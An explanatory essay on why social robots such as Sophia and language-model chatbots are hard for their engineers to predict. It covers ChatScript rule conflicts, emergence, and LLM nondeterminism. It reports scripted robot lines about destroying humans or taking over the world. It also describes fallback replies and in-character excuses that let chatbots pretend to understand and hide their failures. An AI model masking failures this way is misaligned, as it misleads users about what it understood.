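# Why the behaviour of complex social robots can be hard for their own engineers to predict

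## What a social robot consists of and what predicting it means

A social robot is built to interact with people through speech, gaze, facial expression and gesture. It combines human-written lines, software trained on data, sensors and motors. Often a human operator also selects, approves or overrides its output. An engineer can understand each of these parts and still be unable to predict what the robot will say next.

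Sophia, a humanoid made by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics, is a well-known social robot, and its makers have described how it works in some detail. It was first turned on in February 2016 and appeared in public a month later at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas. Saudi Arabia gave it citizenship in 2017. According to Hanson Robotics' *FAQs*, an undated page on the company's website, there have been 24 versions of Sophia, so the name refers to a family of machines whose software has changed a good deal.

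### One question on its way through the robot

In an interview published by the World Economic Forum (2017), a journalist greeted the robot Sophia and asked how it was doing that day. Sophia replied, "Hello everybody. I am Sophia," which didn't answer the question. Several parts of the robot could produce a reply like that.

Riccio (2021), in *Sophia Robot*, gives the fullest description of the path. Thomas Riccio is a theatre director who wrote characters for Hanson Robotics' robots and was the company's creative director until early 2019. He quotes Audrey Brown, one of Sophia's first character writers, on the opening steps. A microphone records the question, and the robot sends the sound file over the internet to Google's servers. A speech recogniser there turns the sound into text and sends back a string of lowercase words without punctuation. The recogniser's behaviour comes from training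 on data, and nobody at Hanson Robotics wrote a rule for each sound. Brown says that most failures in conversation start at this step, and that the recogniser rarely transcribes long sentences with several clauses correctly.

The text then goes to the dialogue system, which runs on ChatScript, a tool for writing conversations. The system is scripted, meaning that people wrote both its responses and the conditions for giving them. It searches the text for keywords and picks the best-fitting response, sometimes choosing one it has not used lately, for variety. A "hello" or a "goodbye" sets off what Brown calls "a little programmed ritual". Such a ritual could explain the reply to the journalist, as could a recogniser that caught only the first word or an operator who started an opening line meant for an audience, but a reader of the interview cannot tell which.

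Cameras also supply information for the same decision. Software detects the face in front of the robot, tracks it and compares it with stored faces (about 30 in 2019). When it finds a match, the robot widens its eyes, tilts its head and greets the person by name, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers. *Loving AI* (Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues, 2017) reports that deep neural networks, which are also learned components, handle vision and help to control movement.

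Once the system has a reply, a speech synthesiser turns the text into sound, and more than 30 small motors, many of them fixed to the inside of the face, shape the robot's expression. If the search for a reply takes a long time, the robot fills the time with programmed movements of its head, face and hands that make it look thoughtful. The motors and the two onboard computers produce so much heat that leaving a wig on the robot for too long can trigger a protective shutdown. Such a robot is a hybrid system, in which scripted and learned components jointly determine what it does.

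### Sophia's control modes

The path above describes open conversation, and Sophia does not always run that way. A control mode is one of several software configurations that the same robot can run. Ben Goertzel, then chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, listed three of them in a blog post of 2018:

- The timeline editor plays a finished script. The team used it for prepared speeches and now and then for interviews whose questions it had in advance.
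- The chatbot selects from a large stock of templates, which are sentences written beforehand with gaps to fill, according to context and a limited analysis of what the person said. Sometimes it takes a response from an online source instead, or generates one stochastically, that is, with an element of chance.
- OpenCog is a cognitive architecture, a framework that joins reasoning, perception, language and action in one system. Its designers had artificial general intelligence in mind, meaning machine intelligence as broad as a person's. In 2018 it was still mostly a research project.

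Even the timeline editor does not specify all of the robot's behaviour. Goertzel told Quartz in 2017 that when Sophia recites a text, machine learning fits the facial expressions and pauses to the words. An engineer may therefore know the whole speech without knowing when an eyebrow will rise. At the other extreme, the team wrote none of the sentences in a dialogue that OpenCog ran at a research conference in 2016. The dialogue came largely from statistical models trained on the novels of Philip K. Dick.

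Goertzel wrote that most of Sophia's public appearances used the timeline editor or the chatbot. He said that he and David Hanson, the company's founder, tended not to like the scripted approach and preferred to appear with Sophia in "a mode where we can't predict what she's going to say next", meaning the chatbot or OpenCog.

Other accounts from inside the company give different estimates of how often that happened. Riccio, citing his colleague Jeanne Lim, writes that 90% of Sophia's events were scripted at first. He adds that the robot later moved between script and chatbot. Hanson Robotics says in its FAQ that Sophia's prepared speeches mix scripted dialogue with technician-moderated AI, but that the robot converses autonomously "most of the time".

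Differences in dates and units may explain some of the gap. Riccio's figure counts events and is from the early period, while the FAQ is undated and seems to be about time spent with people. The word "autonomous" can also mean different things. A chatbot that picks prewritten lines without a human operator is autonomous in one sense, although a person wrote every line.

The accounts conflict more plainly over what drives the open conversation. The FAQ credits OpenCog, but Goertzel, who had the most reason to want OpenCog used on stage, wrote in 2018 that it seldom was. *Meet Sophia, the Robot That Looks Almost Human* (Greshko, 2018) likewise described prewritten trees of responses in conversations with journalists. The FAQ may describe a later period, since Goertzel also reported that OpenCog had recently become stable enough to control the robot in real time. But the FAQ is promotional text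 that also claims Sophia learns from every mistake, so Goertzel's account deserves more trust for 2018. Another company page, Hanson Robotics' *Sophia*, mentions a hybrid mode in which writers supply some of the words and people help to steer.

Even for a single appearance, it can be hard to tell how Sophia's remarks were produced. Quartz wrote that Sophia was "being handed the lines" on Jimmy Fallon's *Tonight Show*, but later in the same article wrote that the chatbot was probably running. Whether an engineer could have predicted a given remark depends on which mode was active, and outsiders do not know that for much of Sophia's public record.

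### Exact prediction and range prediction

When Goertzel says that he cannot predict the robot, he means exact prediction, which is knowing the next output in advance. Engineers often settle for range prediction, which is knowing what kinds of output can occur and roughly how often. With the timeline editor, both are possible, at least for the words. With the chatbot, the writers can read every stored template and so know nearly everything Sophia might say, but still be unable to predict her next line. Responses from online sources make even range prediction harder, because the range then includes whatever other people have put on web pages.

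Range prediction can be good enough for selling a product. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, imagine an engineer who develops an office-cleaning robot by artificial evolution, a method that varies and selects control programs automatically instead of having someone write them. In tests, the robot clears away 72% of the rubbish it finds. The client is delighted and wants to buy it, but the engineer cannot fully explain any of the strange paths the robot takes across the floor.

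A complete list of possible outputs may also fail to show which replies could do harm, because that can depend on the question. One of the developers of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, told Riccio that the team had not anticipated questions about depression, loneliness and suicide. The stock reply "I'm sorry, I didn't get that" is harmless in most conversations, but not when someone has asked about ways to die. A useful range prediction for a robot that talks with people therefore has to cover which replies can follow which questions.

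### Why exact prediction fails

There are three separate reasons, and they call for different remedies.

One is chance inside the system. When Sophia's chatbot generates a response stochastically, an engineer who knows the program and has heard the question perfectly can still give only probabilities. (Most computers produce their random numbers from a formula and a starting value, so someone who had recorded that value could in principle replay the choice. In a live conversation nobody is doing so.)

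Engineers can also fail to predict a robot's behaviour because they lack information about the input or about the robot's state, meaning everything the system has stored that can affect its next output. In a pilot study that Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues ran in Hong Kong in September 2017, for example, the robot Sophia led ten people, one at a time, through meditation exercises. It was supposed to give the next instruction after a set pause, or sooner if the person spoke. During one session Eddie Monroe, who led the technical work, checked the transcript on his laptop in the corridor and saw that Sophia had said nothing for eight minutes. He suspected the browser connection and refreshed it, but nothing changed. Through the window in the door he saw the participant and Sophia opposite each other, both with their eyes closed.

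Monroe had never seen the robot do that, but he could explain it. The team had added blink mirroring the night before, and the software was copying a man whose eyes stayed shut. Monroe had lacked one fact about the input. When the robot went silent, a prompt from the team got it going again, and the fault did not return. Monroe later asked the operator what had happened, and the operator joked about a bit flipping "in the quantum field". Some part of the robot's state had presumably gone wrong, but nobody had a record of it. Goertzel describes the control script in this study as fairly simple.

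The third reason is that there can be too many cases to work through, even if the engineer knows everything and nothing happens by chance. Riccio estimates that "Hello, how are you?" has 10 to 20 typical answers. If a person has only ten plausible things to say at each turn, there are 10¹⁰, or ten billion, possible conversations after ten turns. A tester who checked one every second would need more than 300 years. The engineer can run any one of these conversations to find out what happens, but can't run them all.

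An engineer who hears only that a robot is "unpredictable" learns little about what to fix, because the causes need different remedies. Better logs would have helped Monroe, but they can only show the result of a random draw afterwards. Removing the random draw would still leave ten billion conversations.

### Surprise as a test of emergence

Roboticists often call behaviour emergent when it appears in the running system without anyone having programmed it directly. Ronald and Sipper quote the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who asks why engineers cannot exactly predict the behaviour of a robot with emergent behaviour, given that the functions coordinating it are algorithms and contain no surprises.

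In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère had proposed a test to take the place of a formal definition. They wrote it for artificial life, a field that studies lifelike behaviour in programs and machines. It sets three conditions:

1. A designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a design language L1.
2. An observer who is fully aware of the design describes the overall behaviour of the running system, in a different language L2.
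3. The causal link between what the designer programmed in L1 and what the observer sees in L2 is not obvious to the observer, who therefore feels surprise.

For Sophia, L1 would contain keywords, templates and motor commands, and L2 would contain remarks such as "it changed the subject" or "it teased the host". People are easily surprised, so Ronald and Sipper give weight to how long the surprise lasts once the observer tries to connect the two descriptions. In Hong Kong, the closed eyes stopped being puzzling as soon as Monroe thought of the blink mirroring, but the silence remained puzzling.

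So emergence depends on what the observer knows. A joke on stage may surprise the engineer who built the robot's neck but not the writer who typed the joke. An audience's amazement doesn't count, because the test's second condition requires full knowledge of the design. Ronald and Sipper write that the emergence "subsides" as engineers gain experience with a method. The definition in *Detection and emergence* (Bonabeau and Dessalles, 1997) had also given the observer an explicit role.

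The property disappears when someone studies the code, so it arguably belongs to the reader of the code and not to the robot. Read literally, the test also seems to apply as readily to a persistent, unexplained fault as to clever behaviour. But Ronald and Sipper claim little for the test. They modelled it on Turing's test for intelligence to avoid disputes over definitions, and they propose a practical use: a product that earns the label should face stricter testing before release. They hope such products will show "unsurprising surprise", behaviour that the designers cannot fully explain but that stays within known bounds, which is close to range prediction without exact prediction.

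In an interview with Jewell (2018) for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Hanson said that emergence seems key to humanlike creativity and suggested that machines will probably need it for "true deep intelligence". The surprise test does not support that idea, because it detects a gap in someone's understanding of a design, and people can have such a gap about even a vacuum cleaner.

### The puppet dispute

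On 4 January 2018 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that Sophia was to AI "as prestidigitation is to real magic", and suggested calling it "Potemkin AI" or "Wizard-of-Oz AI". Goertzel replied in Business Insider's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'* that he had never pretended Sophia was near human-level intelligence, and that the robot ran different programs on different occasions. He said that nobody, including Facebook and Google, had built general intelligence, and he thought it outrageous to call Facebook's narrow systems real AI but not Sophia's.

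LeCun went further in a Facebook post on 17 January, quoted by The Daily Dot, in which he called Sophia a puppet with "no feeling, no opinions, and zero understanding of what it says". Goertzel's reply came before this post, but the two men's views on Sophia's understanding were not very far apart. Goertzel had told Quartz that Sophia "doesn't understand everything she's saying". Hanson, however, had agreed on the *Tonight Show* that the robot was "basically alive", and he told Jewell that its software gave it "rudimentary understanding" in conversation.

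A puppet has a puppeteer who knows its next move. That description fits the timeline editor well but the chatbot badly, since according to Goertzel the people beside the robot did not know what was coming. This does not refute LeCun's charge about understanding, which could be entirely correct even of a machine that surprises its makers every day.

Unpredictable talk is not evidence that a robot understands what it says, because such talk is no more likely from a robot that understands than from one that does not. An engineer can make the chatbot harder to predict by adding a random choice among templates, and easier to predict by removing it, without changing what, if anything, the robot understands. The eight minutes of silence in Hong Kong were also unpredicted, but they were not a sign of insight. Unpredictability is not evidence against understanding either, because a person who knows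 a subject well may explain it differently each time.

Predictability is also poor evidence that a robot lacks understanding. A competent adult's answer to seven times eight is predictable because the adult understands multiplication. Quartz reported that in its research configuration Sophia could answer simple questions about its surroundings, such as whether a door was open. An engineer who can see the door knows in advance what the right answer will be. If the robot kept answering correctly while someone opened and closed the door, that would be better evidence that its words were connected to the room than an unexpected joke would be.

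## How written scripts produce replies their authors did not foresee

The lines in one of Sophia's prepared speeches come in a fixed order, whatever the audience does. In a rule-based conversation, people have also written every line, but the visitor's words determine which one comes next. A writer can know exactly what each rule does on its own and still not know which of several hundred rules the next question will trigger.

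### How a pattern-matching engine chooses a reply

Bruce Wilcox wrote ChatScript, the tool behind Sophia's dialogue system. He and Sue Wilcox used it to build the chatbots Suzette, Rosette and Angela, which together won two first places and a second in the Loebner Prize, a contest where judges try to tell programs from people. *Making it Real* (Wilcox and Wilcox, 2013) describes ChatScript in enough detail for a reader to trace how it processes a sentence.

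A rule consists mainly of a pattern and a reply. The pattern `I * love * you` matches any statement with those three words in that order, whatever comes between them, and the reply is "That is sweet of you." It also matches "I love steak and I hate you". If the writer allows at most two words in each gap, the pattern no longer matches that sentence but still matches "I do not love you", so the writer adds a condition that "not" must be absent. A loose pattern matches sentences the writer never had in mind, but tightening it makes it miss sentences it should match, and nobody can write enough rules to fit every possible input exactly.

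In the Wilcoxes' own chatbots, the search for a reply runs roughly like this:

1. The engine tidies the sentence. It corrects spelling and also matches words in a basic form, so that "walked" counts as "walk", and "me" and "my" count as "I".
2. It tries the rules of the current topic from top to bottom and stops at the first one that produces a reply.
3. If none does, it tries other topics whose keywords occur in the sentence, and skips the rest of the script.
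4. It then tries a set of answers that belong to no particular topic.
5. Last come the fallback replies, which the Wilcoxes call quibbles. These let the chatbot stall and pretend to have understood.

Quibbles make up 18% of Angela's roughly 16,000 rules. Most offer several replies, and the engine picks one at random. Someone who asks about free will might hear "I did, but someone stole it yesterday."

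The reply also depends on what the chatbot has just said, because a follow-up rule applies only on the turn after the line it belongs to. In *An interview with the artificially intelligent robot Sophia*, the 2017 interview that opened with the mismatched greeting, Edwards asked whether the robot had seen *Blade Runner*. Sophia asked if he meant the book or the movie. He said "The movie", and Sophia carried on about the movie version. A follow-up rule that matched "book" or "movie" would produce that reply. Edwards then asked about the differences between the book and the movie, and Sophia asked whether he had ever pictured himself spending time with a robot. The follow-up rules seem to have run out, although Edwards could not see them.

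By default, ChatScript also switches a rule off once it has fired, so that the chatbot does not repeat itself. The list of rules still available is part of the system's state and changes with every turn, so the same question can get a different answer the second time.

### Five sensible rules and a wrong answer

Here is an invented script for a robot that greets visitors in a museum. The engine reads from the top and gives the reply from the first rule whose keywords all occur in the question, in any order. It uses each rule only once per group of visitors, except the last rule, which it can repeat.

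| Rule | Words required | Reply | Question the writer had in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | where, toilet | "Down the stairs and to the left." | "Where is the toilet?" |
| 2 | you, hurt | "No, I would never hurt anyone." | "Would you hurt me?" |
| 3 | help | "Of course. What would you like to know?" | "Can you help me?" |
| 4 | how, old, you | "I was switched on last year." | "How old are you?" |
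| 5 | none | "Perhaps! What do you think?" | anything else |

A visitor says, "Can you help me, I've hurt my hand." The sentence contains "you" and "hurt", so rule 2 fires and the robot says, "No, I would never hurt anyone."

The writer could move rule 3 above rule 2. The visitor would then hear "Of course. What would you like to know?", which is a little better. But a child who asks "Would you help other robots hurt us?" would now get the same cheerful answer.

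So the writer leaves the order alone and adds a new rule at the top. If the sentence contains "my" and "hurt", the robot says, "I'm sorry. I'll call someone straight away." This fixes the case of the injured hand, but the rule also fires when a girl asks, "Would you hurt my little brother?", a question that the old script handled well. The robot tells her that it is sorry and will call someone straight away. The writer could stop the new rule from firing when the sentence contains "would", but then a visitor who says, "Would you get someone, I've hurt my hand," again hears that the robot would never hurt anyone.

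The rule against repetition can cause an unintended reply even if nobody changes the script. One child asks, "Would you hurt me?" and gets the reassuring answer. When a second child in the same group asks the same thing, the robot says, "Perhaps! What do you think?" because Rule 2 has already fired and no other rule fits.

Wilcox and Wilcox describe a real case of one rule blocking another. A rule that looked for "you" and "parent" produced the reply "I love my parents". Because it stood above the rule for "Are your parents alive?", that question got the wrong reply. They could fix this by swapping the two rules or by making the first one ignore sentences with "alive", "living" or "dead".

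ChatScript has an automatic check for this kind of fault. The writer stores a sample question with each rule, and the engine reports whether an earlier rule captures it. The museum script passes both before and after the repair because each sample question reaches the right rule. The check can find a fault only if somebody has thought of a question that reveals it.

Whole topics can also conflict. Angela's 75 lines of conversation about burial customs included questions about whether the user's grandparents were still alive, so "grandparents" became a keyword for burial as well as for family. Bruce Wilcox moved the material to the family topic and deleted the keywords from the burial topic.

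### Why testers cannot try every conversation

Suppose a script has 400 rules, any of which can fire at each of six turns. There are then 400⁶ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. A computer running a thousand conversations a second would need about 130,000 years to get through them.

That is an upper limit. Switching off each rule after use hardly lowers it, since 400 × 399 × 398 × 397 × 396 × 395 is still about 3.9 × 10¹⁵. Topics and follow-up rules lower it far more, because they prevent most rules from firing at any given turn. If only 20 rules could fire at each turn, there would be 20⁶ sequences, or 64 million, and the same computer could finish within a day.

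But someone also has to judge whether each reply suits the question. At ten seconds per conversation, a person working nonstop would need 20 years to check 64 million of them. Each sequence of rules also represents a huge number of actual conversations, because a single pattern fits many different sentences.

Testers group questions that they expect to behave alike, such as "How old are you?" and "What is your age?", and try only one of them. This works fairly well for single questions. The Wilcoxes kept a file of 585 questions that the chatbot Angela had to answer correctly. They collected these from the questions Angela asks users, since people tend to ask such questions back. After that, human testers talked to Angela, sometimes for hours.

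Grouping sentences is of limited help because testers group them by meaning, while the engine selects rules by wording. A person would see "Would you hurt me?" and "Would you hurt my little brother?" as the same case, but after the repair they trigger different rules.

The history of the conversation is harder still to group. The last rule to fire often decides the current topic and which follow-up rules apply, so it is unsafe to treat histories as equivalent because they used the same rules. Even if a tester ignored the order of the six rules, this would divide the number of sequences by 720, the number of possible orders, and leave about 5.5 × 10¹².

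Suzette's replies depended on what the user had said earlier in the conversation. Its script kept track of whether the character "liked" the user. Compliments, agreement and long sentences increased this liking, while insults and short sentences reduced it. If the dislike became strong enough, Suzette began to speculate about how it might harm the user. A tester who asked each question once, politely, would probably never have seen those lines. At the 2010 Loebner contest, a judge asked Suzette how it would vote and kept repeating the question. Its replies went from asking him to stop, to anger, to boredom, and the judge decided that he was talking to a human. The Wilcoxes had written every stage of this, but the sequence depended on the judge repeating his question.

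### Sophia on love and on destroying humans

At Web Summit, a technology conference, in 2019, someone asked Hanson Robotics' robot Sophia whether it had ever been in love, and it replied, "No. I don't do sexual activities." *Sophia the Robot Says She Doesn't Have Sex, Confusing Creators* (Robitzki, 2019) reports that Amit Kumar Pundley, the company's president and chief technology officer, went through the chat history and found that nobody had scripted the exchange. The chat system had recognised only a few words of the question and used them to pull a reply from its offline database. A writer had presumably meant the line for a question about sex.

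The company has published no such account of Sophia's most famous remark. In a CNBC television interview in March 2016, David Hanson asked the robot, "Do you want to destroy humans? Please say no." redOrbit's *Sophia the robot is too creepy and humanlike* gives the answer as "Okay. I will destroy humans." TheBlaze's *I Will Destroy Humans* (2016) treated the remark as an admission of what the robot wanted.

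Riccio comes closest to explaining the line "Okay, I want to destroy humans." He lists it among several provocative statements that Audrey Brown wrote in Sophia's early days, and says they were meant to draw media attention. If he is right, a writer intended the sentence. But he was not on the writing team at the time, and the company document he cites dates from 2017, a year after the interview. He also does not say what triggered the line, and the cause is undocumented. The timeline editor could have played it, an operator could have selected it, or the chatbot could have found it by pattern matching.

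If Sophia's reply came from pattern matching, a rule that looks for "destroy" and "humans" could have produced it. Such a rule would fire whether or not the speaker added "please say no", just as the love rule fired on "I do not love you". The reply could also have been a fallback. When the Wilcoxes' chatbots could not interpret a yes/no question, they gave a clever comeback or picked yes, no or maybe at random. The Wilcoxes mention "random inadvertent acceptance of unusual requests" as one result, and "Okay. I will" sounds like an answer to a request. Angela was a different chatbot, though, and outsiders cannot check Sophia's script for either mechanism because Hanson Robotics keeps the robot's lines private. Given Brown's line and the way Hanson put the question, a deliberate joke seems at least as likely as an accident.

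Similar jokes were already in the company's files. In 2008 Riccio and Hanson wrote lines for Bina48, an earlier robot that portrays a woman called Bina Rothblatt. In one line, the robot promises to take over the world someday and adds that this is a good thing. The line ends a long reply to the question "What happens when you see a human face?", where someone checking the script for threats would be unlikely to look. Nothing indicates that it ever reached Sophia. But Sophia's writers built its character by reworking the databases of earlier robots, because starting from nothing cost too much, and Bina48's database alone would fill several hundred printed pages. Writers who inherit that much text may be responsible for lines they have never read.

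Later in 2016 an interviewer in Hong Kong raised the subject again, and Sophia answered, "No I don't want that anymore, now I like humans," according to Inverse's *Sophia the Humanoid Robot Says She Doesn't Want to Kill Humans ... "Anymore"*. When Edwards asked in 2017 whether it had once said it would kill all humans, the robot replied, without saying yes or no, that it was full of human wisdom and altruistic intentions. The writers may well have added both replies after the CNBC interview to deal with a question that was bound to return.

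### Faults written as character

Riccio began writing for the company's robots in 2005, when their hardware and software often failed. His job included making a glitch, a delay or an irrelevant answer seem like part of the performance. He wrote default lines for when a robot could not interpret what someone had said. The Einstein robot might apologise and explain, "I was thinking how black holes bend time and space." The robot portrait of the novelist Philip K. Dick responded suspiciously, "How do I know you are what you say you are?"

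The choice of characters helped too. People thought of Einstein and Dick as eccentric geniuses, but few knew how either man had talked. Bina Rothblatt tended to jump between subjects, so the robot's irrelevant answers sounded like her. Sophia's backstory made the robot very young and still learning, and Riccio found that audiences forgave its mistakes and even warmed to it because of them. The Wilcoxes did much the same with Suzette, whose memories were supposedly artificial and breaking down, which explained why it could not answer some questions.

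This is good writing for a performance. A robot that announced every failure would be tiresome, and the default lines suit almost any question because they do not try to answer it. But they also hide the failure from the person talking to the robot. "I'm sorry, I didn't get that" tells people to repeat themselves, whereas someone who hears a line about black holes has no reason to and may think the Einstein robot was just lost in thought.

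A scripted reply can also fit a situation by chance. When Edwards asked Sophia how it learned things, the robot asked for his opinion on the Bitcoin bubble. He had just come from a panel on whether Bitcoin was a bubble, which Sophia could not have known. The reply had nothing to do with his question, but he found it funny, partly because of the coincidence.

Even people who work on a robot can find it hard to tell what is producing its replies. In AI Podcast's *Sophia is not AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, Goertzel said that he could not always tell which of Sophia's control systems was running from three or four minutes of conversation, though he could from half an hour. He also described an experiment in Austin in which visitors talked to the Philip K. Dick robot while a colleague in another room secretly supplied its replies. The team then introduced the visitors to the colleague, but the visitors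 still insisted that they had been talking to Dick.

An engineer who wants to find the faults therefore has to look at the logs rather than the audience. Hanson Robotics used the chat history to work out what had gone wrong with Sophia's answer to the question about love. Riccio, who had left the company by then, quotes the same answer in his article as an example of Sophia deftly deflecting the subject of sex.

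## Why a language model can answer the same question differently

Hanson Robotics could trace Sophia's odd answer about love because the sentence was stored in a database. A robot that uses a language model to talk has no such database to search. A language model is a trained network that produces text by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or piece of a word. It works from a prompt, which contains the builders' written instructions and the conversation so far. An engineer can save the prompt, send it again unchanged, and get a different reply.

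### Choosing the next token

At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. The exponential function, exp, makes every value positive. The sum runs over all the tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities.

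Suppose the museum robot from the invented script now runs on a language model. A visitor asks what to see first, and the robot has so far generated "You should start with the". For simplicity, assume only three tokens can come next: "dinosaurs" with a score of 2, "clocks" with 1 and "paintings" with 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that total gives the probabilities in the middle column of this table.

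| Next token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dinosaurs | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| clocks | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| paintings | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

(Two of the columns add up to 101% because of rounding.) A temperature of 0.5 doubles every score before the exponential. A token that scores one point higher than another is then 7.4 times as likely to be chosen, instead of 2.7 times. The order of the tokens stays the same at every temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, and at zero the software takes the token with the highest score.

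An engineer can repeat these draws by fixing the seed, the starting value of the random numbers. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this randomness from variation in the arithmetic and in how servers handle requests, which fixing the seed does not remove.

### How one token changes the rest of a reply

Each token the software draws becomes part of the input for the next step. After "dinosaurs", the museum robot will probably talk about skeletons and send the visitor to the ground floor. After "clocks", it will probably mention pendulums and send the visitor upstairs. If the visitor then asks "How old are they?", a good answer is more than 66 million years for the dinosaurs and perhaps 300 years for the clocks. The two conversations stay different even if the software picks the most probable token at every later step.

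A robot's replies can vary even when its language model strongly favours one token at each step. If the top token has a 90% chance at each of 40 steps, the robot picks the top token all 40 times in only about 1.5% of its replies (0.9⁴⁰). Many of the other replies will mean nearly the same thing, with "begin" in place of "start", for example, so the number of different replies is a poor measure of how much their content varies.

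### Variation at temperature zero

Rounding often makes a language model give different replies to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw.

A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different totals from the same three numbers, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it adds 4 to 1000, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000. If it then adds another 4, it rounds to 1000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Real processors keep more digits, but a language model adds up a great many numbers to get each score, and small differences remain.

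*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, explains when the order of addition changes. The team multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor, which has many cores working in parallel, and got results that matched to the last bit. Parallel processing alone therefore cannot be the cause, although a common view is that the order changes because whichever core finishes first adds its result first.

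The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling. Servers process several users' requests together, in a batch, because this is faster. Each core can do a whole sum by itself when the batch is large, but when it is small, the software may split each sum among several cores to keep them all busy, which changes the order of addition. The answer a museum visitor gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server.

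He's team measured this effect by asking the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, after "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the team replaced the server's arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

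That result shows that the variation is one of the causes of failed prediction. The server produces the same outputs whenever it is given the same set of requests, so nothing random happens inside it. The robot's engineer lacks information about the input because they cannot see other customers' requests. Monroe also lacked information in the corridor in Hong Kong, but could look through a window.

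One prompt on one model cannot show how common such changes are. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, counted them over 32,640 next-token choices by a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They processed each text alone and then in a batch of 32, and the top token changed 62 times (0.19%). When they processed each text alone a second time, nothing changed. In all 62 cases, the two leading tokens had scores less than 0.05 apart, which at temperature 1 makes their relative chances of being picked roughly 51 to 49. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which the highest score usually stays highest, but a tiny error can swap two tokens with nearly equal scores, and the text can diverge from there.

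If each token in a 400-token reply independently had that 0.19% chance of changing, 53% of replies would differ somewhere. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had small models solve school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers differed in at least one token between the two batch sizes. The close match is partly luck, since the two tests used different number formats. Training the model to keep its two leading tokens further apart lowered the share of differing answers to 38.1%, but also reduced accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

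In the same experiments, the effect of batch size depended on the length of the text. With texts of 512 tokens, batch size made no difference to the scores of the leading tokens. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between those scores at about 54% of the steps. An engineer who tests a robot with prompts of one length might therefore see perfect repeatability, then lose it when a conversation is shorter or longer. The lengths at which this happens depend on the model, the software and the processor, so a length that gives repeatable results on one system may not do so on another.

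Rounding can also change the answer at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats it as a small shift in all the token probabilities. In the museum example, the model picks "dinosaurs" whenever the random number is below about 0.665. If rounding lowers that boundary very slightly and the number falls between the old and new boundaries, the robot talks about clocks instead, even though the engineer fixed the seed.

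### What hosted models offer in late 2026

A company that runs an open model on its own machines can have repeatable output if it accepts slower replies. In the Thinking Machines test, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests normally and 42 seconds with an improved version of the fixed-order routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used server program, built on that work to add a repeatable mode. Using 32-bit numbers is another option. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changed tokens with them, but this method needed roughly twice the memory and computing.

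A company that rents a model over the internet has less control. In 2023 OpenAI offered a seed setting and a "fingerprint", a code that identifies the server's configuration. It said that if both matched across requests, outputs would "mostly be identical". Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that replies can vary even then, and that longer ones are generally less repeatable.

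By November 2026 OpenAI was phasing out the seed and the fingerprint, which its reference page *Create chat completion* lists as deprecated. The page also says of the seed that "Determinism is not guaranteed".

The temperature setting is also disappearing from some leading models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove it whenever a model uses reasoning, which means producing intermediate text before the answer. Developers cannot set the temperature of GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol at all, because they cannot switch reasoning off in those models as they can in three others in the family. Reasoning also adds tokens at which two runs can diverge before the robot speaks.

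According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.7 ignore a temperature setting without reporting an error. An engineer who still sends a temperature of zero would see the request succeed and could easily believe that the random draw was off.

### Changes of wording and long conversations

Visitors word the same question differently. One might ask "What should I see first?" and another "Where do I start?" The second wording might give "dinosaurs" a score of 1.4 and "clocks" 1.6. At temperature zero, the robot would then recommend the clocks every time it received that wording, even on a server whose arithmetic never varied. Sensitivity to wording is therefore separate from variation between runs. To tell them apart, an engineer has to send each wording many times and check whether the answers differ more between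 wordings than between repeats of the same wording.

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones, from very polite to very rude, changing only the tone, and put them to ChatGPT-4o. It answered 80.8% of the very polite versions correctly and 84.8% of the very rude ones. That is a difference of two questions out of 50, and the model is now old, so the result doesn't justify advising visitors to be rude to a robot. Still, the researchers were surprised that rudeness helped.

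The wording of the builders' own instructions can also affect the answer. OpenAI says, without giving figures, that GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than its earlier models but can also be more sensitive to information in its context, and that unclear or conflicting guidance may cause it to stop work early. A sentence added to a robot's prompt to deal with one question may therefore change its answer to another, much as the new rule about injured hands did in the museum script.

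The prompt changes over a long conversation because every question and reply becomes part of it. A wrong assumption in the second reply is still in the prompt when the model produces the tenth, and can affect that answer too. This gradual change in the model's answers is called conversational drift, and it can happen even if the model chooses none of its words at random.

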